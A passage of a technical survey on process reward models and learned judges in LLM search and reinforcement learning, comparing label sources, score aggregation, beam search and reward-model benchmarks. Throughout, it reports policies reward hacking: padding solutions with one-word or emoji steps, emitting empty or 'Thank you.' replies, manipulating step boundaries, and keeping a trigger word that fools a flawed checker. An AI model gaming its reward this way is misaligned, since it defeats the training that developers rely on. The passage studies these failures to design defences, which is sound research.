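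Updating a judge does not protect it from exploitation if its new scores come from the policy itself. *Checking the Checkers* also compares results from rewarding a policy for its own confidence. When a frozen copy of the model did the scoring, exploitation began near step 100, while a scorer that changed along with the policy worked for 150 steps. Longer runs in other studies collapsed even with the changing scorer. A useful update needs labels from a more reliable source for the current policy's responses.

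Egashira and colleagues tested how often training needs a correct checker by alternating one with their flawed checker. When they used the correct checker on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, they had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases, the policy kept writing the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then approved every answer, so its steps gave no signal, and the policy learned only from the correct checker.

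## Process reward models in search and in reinforcement learning

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, whereas the judges in the earlier sections score only the finished response. Step scores let a developer abandon a bad line of reasoning before the policy finishes it, or reward the good steps in a solution whose final answer is wrong. But the developer has to combine the scores, and a rule that works well for choosing among solutions can ruin a policy when used in training.

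### What a step score can mean

A step is usually one line or paragraph of a solution. Its score may measure whether the step is correct, the policy's chance of reaching the right answer after it, or the change in that chance. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls this change progress. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 40% of attempts, and compare four possible first steps.

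| First step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 90% | +50 points |
| Expands every bracket, which makes the algebra messy | Yes | 25% | −15 points |
| Makes a slip that the policy usually notices | No | 35% | −5 points |

A PRM that scores correctness gives the first three steps the same rating, while one that scores the chance of success rates the slip higher than the messy expansion. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* notes that a logically correct step doesn't necessarily make a correct final answer more likely.

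The meaning of a process reward model's scores depends on the labels used to train it. For PRM800K, the best-known collection of human labels, annotators marked individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, needs only problems with known answers. A language model writes several continuations from the end of each step, and the share that reach the right answer becomes that step's label.

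Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, generated eight continuations per step and usually labeled a step correct if any of them reached the right answer. This rule can mislabel both wrong and correct steps. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight continuations succeeds in 83% of cases, so the wrong step is labeled correct. If a correct step leads to the right answer only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 43% of cases, so the correct step is labeled wrong. Even so, requiring more continuations to succeed produced worse PRMs in their tests.

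A language model can also judge each step of a solution. Developers use these verdicts as training labels, or use the model itself as the PRM. Such a generative verifier writes an explanation and then a word such as "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, instead of outputting a number directly.

### Finding errors and picking answers

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B model separately on labels from each of the three sources and tested the resulting PRMs in two ways. In best-of-8, each PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics benchmarks. On the ProcessBench benchmark, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

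| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The best-of-8 results are within a point of each other, so their order may be due to chance, but the differences in finding errors are large. In the best-of-8 test, all three PRMs did worse than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

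Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because policies often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, especially on hard problems. A PRM that detects the flaw gives the solution a low score, but best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so the low score counts against the PRM. Most public PRMs they tested caught fewer than half of the flawed solutions with right answers. Four of these PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were largely scoring the answer.

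As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the training solutions on which Monte Carlo estimation and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was. In a test on the 860,000 examples, about 40% passed the filter, and training on these worked as well for finding errors as training on the judge's labels for the whole set. The team also released a 7B PRM trained with this filter, which reached 67.6% in best-of-8 and an F1 of 73.5.

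### Reranking finished solutions

To choose among finished solutions, a developer has to turn each solution's step scores into one number. Common choices are the minimum, the product and the score of the last step.

The product makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) expresses the probability that a partial solution is correct as the product of the probabilities for its steps. Multiplying also gives long solutions lower scores. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.36 for twenty. The minimum step score doesn't shrink this way, though a longer solution has more chances to include an unfairly low score.

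Multiplying the step scores or taking their minimum doesn't suit scores that estimate the chance of eventual success. Suppose a right solution starts unpromisingly and gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, while a wrong one gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.09 and 0.14 and the minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so both rules pick the wrong solution. The last scores, 0.9 and 0.4, give the right order. The early estimate of 0.2 meant only that success was unlikely at that point, and the last estimate takes the later steps into account. Zhang and colleagues found in practice that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo estimates, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a language-model judge.

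In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and combined its scores using a weighted sum that approximates their minimum. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the policy solved 42.4% in a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per problem, choosing the most common answer gave 57.4% and choosing by the PRM gave 62.6%. When they later used the same PRM as a reward in training, the results varied greatly depending on how they combined its scores.

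### Beam search

In beam search, the PRM guides the policy while it is still writing. The search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. The policy writes several possible next steps for each, the PRM scores the extended solutions, and the search keeps the best. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept 4 partial solutions and tried 4, 8 or 12 next steps for each, so at the widest setting the PRM chose 4 out of 48 at every step. At that setting, a PRM trained on both step labels and final outcomes beat one trained only on outcomes by 4.9% on each of two mathematics benchmarks. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are guesses at the step labels, did much worse.

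If the policy can't recover from a flawed step, the search can succeed only while the beam contains at least one sound partial solution. The order within the beam doesn't matter until the final choice, and adding the same constant to all scores at one depth has no effect. With a beam of four, the search fails when four flawed partial solutions score above every sound one. Wrongly rejecting a sound step does little harm if another survives. Giving a flawed step a high score does more harm, because the step takes up a place in the beam and the policy builds on it.

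These failures add up over a long solution. If the search has a 1% chance of losing its last sound partial solution at each step, it has an 82% chance of still having one after twenty steps. At 5% per step, that chance falls to 36%.

False positives are common in current PRMs. Agrawal and colleagues found that the Qwen team's 7B PRM, which did well at finding first errors, approved 69.3% of the flawed steps in another benchmark, PRMBench. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout, so a PRM can do fairly well in training by approving most steps.

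The PRISM method trains the PRM to score a correct next step above an incorrect one that follows the same partial solution. To get more pairs without new labels, it also uses steps from later in a solution as incorrect next steps, because they come too early. PRISM cut the false positive rate to 47.1%, but raised the false negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. With the same policies, it improved accuracy by up to 22% in beam search and up to 33% in best-of-n. Some of the mathematics tests used only 100 problems.

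PRISM's loss compares only next steps that follow the same partial solution, but beam search also compares steps that follow different ones. Adding a constant to the scores of every step that follows one partial solution doesn't change the loss, just as adding a constant to the scores of every response to one prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. If one partial solution has a large constant, its next steps could push those of the others out of the beam. PRISM's good results may partly depend on its starting model, which had already learned an absolute standard of correctness.

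Another drawback of scoring steps by their estimated chance of success is that beam search can drop a step that raised that chance and keep steps that lowered it. Suppose a beam holds two partial solutions. The first has a 60% chance of success, and its possible next steps lead to 58% and 55%. The second has a 30% chance, and its next steps lead to 50% and 20%. Ranking by the chance of success keeps both steps from the first solution and drops the step that raised the second's chance by 20 points. Setlur and colleagues give a similar example and instead rank steps by the chance of success plus a multiple of progress. With a multiplier of 1, the 50% step scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 and ranks first. The beam then keeps it instead of the 55% step, which slightly lowers the immediate chance of success but preserves two different approaches.

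In their tests with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. The reported saving in computation is 1.5 to 5 times in their abstract but 5 to 10 times in their results section.

### How summed rewards pay for padding

In reinforcement learning, the usual rule credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the solution, so the number of steps affects the credit. Suppose a concise, correct solution has three steps that a PRM scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. A padded version adds four restatements of the question at the start, each scored 0.95. A third solution starts with the same restatements but then goes wrong, and its remaining steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2.

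| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Padded, correct | 6.4 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Padded, wrong | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Summing the step rewards gives the padded, wrong solution twice the score of the concise, correct one. Averaging them still scores the padded correct solution above the concise correct one. Taking the minimum gives both correct solutions the same score and the wrong one a much lower score. The PRM's step scores are correct, since restating a question is a correct step, so the problem comes from summing them.

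Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a policy can learn to exploit a process reward model (PRM) during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, adding a PRM's scores to a reward for correct answers. The policy learned to write many short, useless steps, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5.

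| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Plus summed PRM scores, after one of five epochs | 11.2% |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus PRM scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip subtracts a threshold from every step score and sets any positive result to zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. With a threshold of 0.9, the totals for the three solutions in the example are −0.1, −0.1 and −1.3. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The intermediate scores then cancel, so extra steps can't raise the total without limit.

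Both changes prevented the collapse, but the best version scored less than a point higher than training that rewarded only correct answers. Gao and colleagues also tried Clip and Delta together on five stronger models and report gains over that baseline on almost every measure. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, barely improved on its own accuracy from before training, going from 83.30% to 83.38% on MATH when scored on its most likely answer. These early results are stronger evidence that summing PRM scores is dangerous than that the repaired scores help much.

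### Shaping and progress rewards

Potential-based shaping is an older way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Setlur and colleagues trace it to work by Ng and others in 1999. Each partial solution $s_k$ gets a number Φ, its potential, and step k earns the change in potential:

$$F_k = \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k), \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{K} F_i = \Phi(s_{K+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

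Here $s_k$ is the solution before step k, and K is the number of steps. By convention, a finished solution has a potential of zero, so the shaping rewards from step k onward add up to −Φ($s_k$). This sum depends only on what the policy wrote before step k, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. Padding a solution with extra steps therefore adds nothing to the total shaping reward. The policy also can't learn anything from shaping that it wouldn't eventually learn from the outcome reward alone, although a good potential can make the updates less noisy.

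Progress rewards cancel in the same way if the developer adds them up. Summed from step k to the end, they come to the final outcome minus the chance of success before step k, which is the outcome reward with a baseline. To get a different update, Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress:

$$\big(Q^{\pi}(s_k,a_k)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_k,a_k)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k)$$

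$Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success after step $a_k$, and $A^{\mu}$ is the progress the step makes for another policy μ, called the prover. α sets the weight of the progress reward. A step that restates the question without helping the prover earns no progress reward. By contrast, when Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success as the step reward, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

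The prover has to differ from the policy. The policy's own progress is its chance of success after a step minus its chance before, and the chance before is only a baseline. Adding this progress to the reward would therefore make the update larger without changing its direction.

Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's progress over the steps the policy might take, and shrinks when prover and policy disagree strongly about which steps help. This result is the step-level counterpart of the finding on reward variance, and it limits how strong the prover should be. Suppose the policy's chance of success is 10% after one step and 30% after another. A prover that gets four tries and succeeds if any is correct would succeed 34% and 76% of the time, which doubles the gap. With 32 tries, it would succeed 97% and almost 100% of the time, and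 the gap would nearly disappear. In their beam search tests, provers with four tries did better than provers with two or 32.

In reinforcement learning with the 2B and 9B Gemma models, progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 and 15 points over the starting policies. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. Of the two provers, the 2B model worked better for both policies, which shows that a prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. Because the provers differed between search and training, these results don't show how one PRM performs in both uses.

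Gao and colleagues' Delta resembles shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score from the current one, where shaping subtracts the previous step's score. The rewards from step k onward add up to step k's score, so each step is credited with its own score and the final outcome, regardless of later steps' scores. Both Delta and the method from Setlur and colleagues stop long solutions from accumulating credit, but only shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

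A more recent method for search agents, *OASES* (2026), also rewards progress. After each search, it measures how well the model can answer the question from the information gathered so far, and rewards the search according to the improvement. The final answer gets a separate outcome reward.

### Credit from the worst step

Cheng and colleagues start from the observation that developers often rerank solutions by the lowest step score but train policies on the sum. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum as well. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, they use a smoother version in which low scores get most of the weight:

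$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst score remains. The training program can then add up the transformed rewards as usual.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incorrect solution from a training run. The table shows the credit for each step before subtracting a baseline, with T = 1.

| Steps | PRM scores | Credit from the sum | Credit from the smoothed minimum |
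|---|---|---|---|
| Three planning steps | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 | −0.14, −0.19, −0.23 |
| Six solution steps | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | −0.17, −1.07, −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 | −0.27, −0.32, −0.21, −0.25, −0.08, −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards encourages planning and discourages every attempt at a solution, even the correct steps, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. Taking their smoothed minimum instead makes the whole incorrect solution less likely and penalizes the first error most.

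The training runs used the same PRM that had raised MATH accuracy to 62.6% in reranking. Training with summed rewards collapsed after 25 steps, and the policy was soon worse than before training. Using the minimum reward instead of the sum improved the policy. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Correct answers only | PRM, plus correct answers for 10% of problems |
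|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the PRM only, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%. The PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer, and runs with a PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the steps needed without one. Combining the PRM with answer checking gave the best results for all three models, but its 5-point lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one benchmark. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved checkpoint of each run, which probably makes all the trained policies look somewhat better than they are.

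Using the minimum step reward delayed exploitation of the PRM but didn't prevent it. In the run with only PRM rewards, the policy began to exploit the PRM around training step 270 by giving empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect that no solution follows. A response that consists of one harmless step also has no bad step to lower its minimum. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

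The baseline can also reintroduce a length bias. When Cheng and colleagues calculated the baseline from the average reward per step, solutions with more steps lost more credit, and the policy learned to put the whole solution into one very long step.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets step rewards without step labels. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ to recognize correct solutions by how much likelier it makes them than a reference model does. The reward for each token is

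$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Training adds up these rewards over the whole solution, converts the sum to a probability and fits it to the label right or wrong. The result is an implicit PRM, since the sum up to any point serves as a score for the partial solution. In these experiments, adding step labels from Monte Carlo estimation brought no further improvement.

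However, training fits the model only to outcome labels for complete solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that using the model to score partial solutions therefore doesn't match its training. Many ways of dividing the same total score among the tokens would fit the outcome labels equally well.

PRIME updates the implicit PRM during reinforcement learning with the outcomes of the policy's latest solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it then adds the step rewards to the outcome reward and compares each solution with the others for the same problem, without dividing by the standard deviation. These updates make it harder for the policy to exploit an outdated PRM, but they require an outcome label for every solution. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only when these labels are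 binary.

Results from two papers suggest that an implicit PRM can be poor at reranking and still be useful in training. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 tests, two implicit PRMs from PRIME's developers scored 61.6% and 62.0%, the lowest of the PRMs tested and well below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, against 39.5% for its base model and 48.3% for their own run rewarded only for correct answers. The evidence is indirect. PRIME also uses outcome rewards, which may account for most of its gain, and Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which may not suit an implicit PRM.

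### Rewards for fewer false positives

Agrawal and colleagues used the Qwen PRM and their PRISM version in training as well as in search. They trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy with GRPO, using each PRM as the reward.

| Benchmark | Qwen PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

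The clearest gain is on GSM8K, the easiest of these benchmarks, and scores on two of the harder ones were slightly worse. PRISM was better in every search setting, so lower false positive rates seem to have helped more reliably in search. All the scores in training are low, and without the policy's accuracy before training, they don't show whether either PRM improved the policy. Agrawal and colleagues expect false positives to harm training more than false negatives do, but PRISM changed both rates at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

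### Control over step boundaries

The policy decides where each step ends, and it can use this to collect more reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewards the part of a solution before the first error. Under this reward, the policy learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. Much of what would have been one large, wrong step then fell into small, correct ones and earned a reward. Withholding the reward from the end of the correct part greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy.

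Penalizing the number of steps leads the policy to merge steps rather than split them. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) used this penalty to shorten solutions, and after a while the policy began to put several steps into one paragraph. The developers dealt with this by stopping training early. A fixed rule for dividing solutions into steps, such as splitting at line breaks, is therefore safe for scoring finished solutions, but a policy trained on the scores can learn to exploit it.

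### The case against and for process rewards in training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one of the first open reasoning models, gives three reasons for leaving PRMs out of its reinforcement learning. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the model being trained tends to exploit a learned PRM, which then has to be retrained, complicating the whole process. The paper acknowledges that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and guiding search, but reports that their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation.

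Long reasoning makes the second problem worse. A reasoning model often tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this makes it harder to predict the final reward from a partial response, because later text may revise or contradict what came before. A rule that scores a response by its worst step could penalize a useful but mistaken step that the policy later corrected. Most experiments with PRMs in training have used small policies and short mathematical solutions, where such corrections are less common.

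The results from PURE and PRISM support the warning about exploitation, but process rewards can still be useful. Setlur and colleagues needed far fewer training samples when they used them, and Cheng and colleagues needed correct answers for only a tenth of their problems. These reductions matter most for tasks where checking the final result takes a lot of resources.

Process rewards can also help when every solution in a group has the same outcome, since GRPO then can't learn from the outcome reward. If all the attempts fail, a PRM can still favor the ones that got further. *ARBOR* (2026) makes this case for search agents. It scores attempts by comparing some of them in pairs against written criteria for good searching, subtracts the average score, and adds the result to the outcome reward. For this to work, the PRM has to be reliable on failed attempts, because there is no reward for a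 correct answer to outweigh its mistakes, and GRPO's normalization can magnify them.

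## Experiments that put the same judges to several uses

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing uses across studies with different judges, policies and tests. A more direct approach is to test the same judges in several uses and check whether the best judge for one use is also the best for another.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

An early comparison of this kind comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human rater and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used these labels to train and test smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small model, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the large model's score, called the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL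 divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The α terms describe the early gains, and the β terms describe how quickly over-optimization reduces them. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at log d = α′/β′ − 1 for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula came from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

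At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n and over-optimized less. That doesn't make it the safer use, because the two methods accumulate divergence differently. Best-of-n's divergence grows roughly with log n, while PPO's grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, since each step starts from the result of the previous one. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score. When they compared the two methods at the same small-model score, the results looked more alike, though reinforcement learning lagged at first and then reached a higher peak.

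Anyone who compares two uses therefore has to decide how much optimization to apply in each, and KL divergence is a poor way to measure that amount across uses. The experiment was also simpler than real training. The gold score came from another reward model of the same family, its labels had no noise, and the main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

### Seventeen reward models in best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues used one starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, for both uses. In the best-of-16 experiment, each of 113 reward models chose one of Tulu's 16 responses to each problem from seven test sets. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The setup favored a high correlation because the researchers picked a fairly weak model to write the responses. With the stronger models they had tried, so many of the 16 responses were correct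 that the choice mattered little.

For PPO, they trained the Tulu model against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before PPO. Nine of the reward models started from Tulu models and learned from data that included the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the nine policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model that ranked eighth of the nine on the benchmark. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between these nine models' benchmark scores and their best-of-16 results is 0.72, and the correlation with their PPO results is −0.26. The PPO correlation is weak evidence, since policies that differ by at most 1.2 points may differ only by chance.

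Some of this levelling off may come from how Malik and colleagues report their results. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint across several training settings, so a judge that damages the policy late in training can look as good as one that doesn't.

PPO results were much worse when the reward model came from a different model family or was trained on other prompts. The next table covers reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass over the data. Tulu and Skywork are the two preference datasets. The two result columns come from different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

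| Reward model's starting model and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu model, Tulu data (two runs) | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Tulu model, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu model, Skywork data | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama model, Tulu data | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama model, both datasets (two runs) | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

The reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-16. In PPO they produced some of the worst policies, one of them barely better than the starting model. Weaker KL penalties didn't bring these policies level with the others. Training reward models only on Skywork data, by contrast, worsened results in both best-of-16 and PPO.

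The Llama-based models chose well in best-of-16, where the candidates came from the Tulu model, so a general inability to rank that model's responses can't explain their failure in PPO. They chose well even though Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer responses from their own model family. The cause is more likely something that best-of-16 doesn't test, such as the margins between scores or the ranking of responses that the policy learns to write later. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

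The apparent agreement between the two uses also depends heavily on the range of judges compared. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO results is 0.85. Without the three deliberately bad models, which were trained on reversed preferences, the correlation is −0.54, mainly because of the three Llama-based models. Both sets of results distinguish broken judges from working ones, but developers usually have to choose among working judges, and the best-of-16 results gave no useful guidance for making that choice for PPO.

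Full reinforcement learning runs take a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes use best-of-n as a substitute. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) used it instead of separate GRPO runs to compare ways of training a judge. Each judge picked a winner from eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. Winners picked by the judge trained with the proposed method had a win rate 7.6 percentage points higher than those picked by a judge trained with Dr. GRPO. This is good evidence about using the judges for selection, but the results with the Llama-based models show why it may not apply to using them for training.

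### Which kind of accuracy predicts which use

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the two uses with ten reward models, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but trained with different numbers of labels randomly reversed. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much optimizing a policy against the other model raised its score from the gold standard, as a share of the rise from optimizing against the gold standard itself.

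The table shows how well different measures of a reward model predicted this share, as rank correlations. The last three rows use five responses per prompt.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench's own responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on five responses | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
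| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results. The first row supports this, but the next three don't, so the difference seems to depend on the test responses. Reward models with similar accuracy also led to quite different results within each use. Calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor, which is expected for best-of-n because it uses only the order of the scores.

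When Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold score, the tests that best predicted best-of-n results compared middling responses with poor ones, while the tests that best predicted PPO results compared top responses with middling ones. The researchers suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so more of its responses score near the top and the judge has to tell them apart. Early in training, the judge may instead have to tell poor responses from terrible ones.

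In best-of-n, a judge's accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while its accuracy on other kinds of prompts correlated at 0.34 at most. In PPO, the correlation for mathematics accuracy was only 0.15, lower than for any other category. A likely reason is that PPO changes one network on all prompts at once, so a judge's errors on safety or chat prompts can also affect the policy's mathematics. A developer who needs a judge only to select mathematics answers can test it on mathematics, but one who uses it for training has to test it on the whole mix of prompts.

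Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if the judge's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let s be the share of each extra point of score that reflects true quality. They solve the relation numerically, but it has a simple form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

An accuracy of 67% gives s = 0.25, and 75% gives s = 0.5. Under this model, optimizing harder against a judge always yields some real improvement, and two judges with equal accuracy behave alike. The experimental results didn't fit this model well. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold score hardly fell as n grew, while with another it fell for nearly all the judges, including some of similar accuracy. Their errors must have had a different shape, such as heavier tails.

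The ten reward models share a starting model and training data and differ only by random label noise, so they vary much less than the judges a developer might choose from. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten models, so the correlations are less certain than 90 independent pairs would make them.

### A benchmark fitted to over-optimization

If ordinary accuracy is a weak guide, a benchmark could aim to predict over-optimization directly. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried this with 14 public reward models on mathematics. All 14 served in best-of-64. Ten of them trained one policy with PPO, and nine trained another. The researchers measured over-optimization by

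$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where f is the quality of best-of-n when the gold standard selects, g is the quality when the reward model selects, and x measures the KL divergence as n rises to 1,024. A perfect judge has γ = 0. This quantity was closely related to the results in both uses, with an r² (squared correlation) above 0.7 even for PPO. But measuring it took more than 500,000 judgments per reward model, so they looked for a cheaper test that predicts it.

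They compared 16 test designs. Scores on the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, which pairs human solutions with incorrect ones by an early version of GPT-4, were almost unrelated to γ, with an r² of at most 0.03. One reason is that human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Designs with several right and several wrong solutions from a variety of models reached an r² of up to 0.94.

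However, γ and PPO results had different best predictors. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. The designs that best predicted γ used a strict measure, which counts a problem as correct only if every right solution outscores every wrong one. A more lenient measure, the share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order, predicted γ less well but PPO results better. Suppose a reward model scores three right and three wrong solutions, and ranks one wrong solution first, then the three right ones, then the other two wrong ones. It fails the strict test, and best-of-6 picks a wrong solution. But it orders six of the nine pairs correctly, and those six can still push the policy in the right direction.

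Kim and colleagues explain the difference similarly, arguing that PPO needs a steady learning signal more than a strict ranking. They also warn that any benchmark fitted too closely to one measure stops being a good guide to others. Here, γ comes entirely from best-of-n curves, so a benchmark fitted to γ is fitted to best-of-n, and that alone may make it do worse for PPO.

The evidence for the trade-off is limited. With ten reward models, the 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93, which easily includes 0.83. The two policies also had different learning rates and KL penalties in PPO. For code and safety, Kim and colleagues tested their design only with best-of-16.

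Matching right and wrong responses on everything except the property being tested may help in other areas too. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both responses are good in general but only one meets a particular user's wishes. Human raters scored both kinds of response highly for factuality and relevance, but for personal fit they gave about 4.9 out of 5 to the responses that met the user's wishes and 1.5 to the others. The paper reports that scores on this benchmark predict results in best-of-n and PPO better than scores on earlier personalized benchmarks do. The best judge tested was just under 76% accurate.

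### The same labels before and during training

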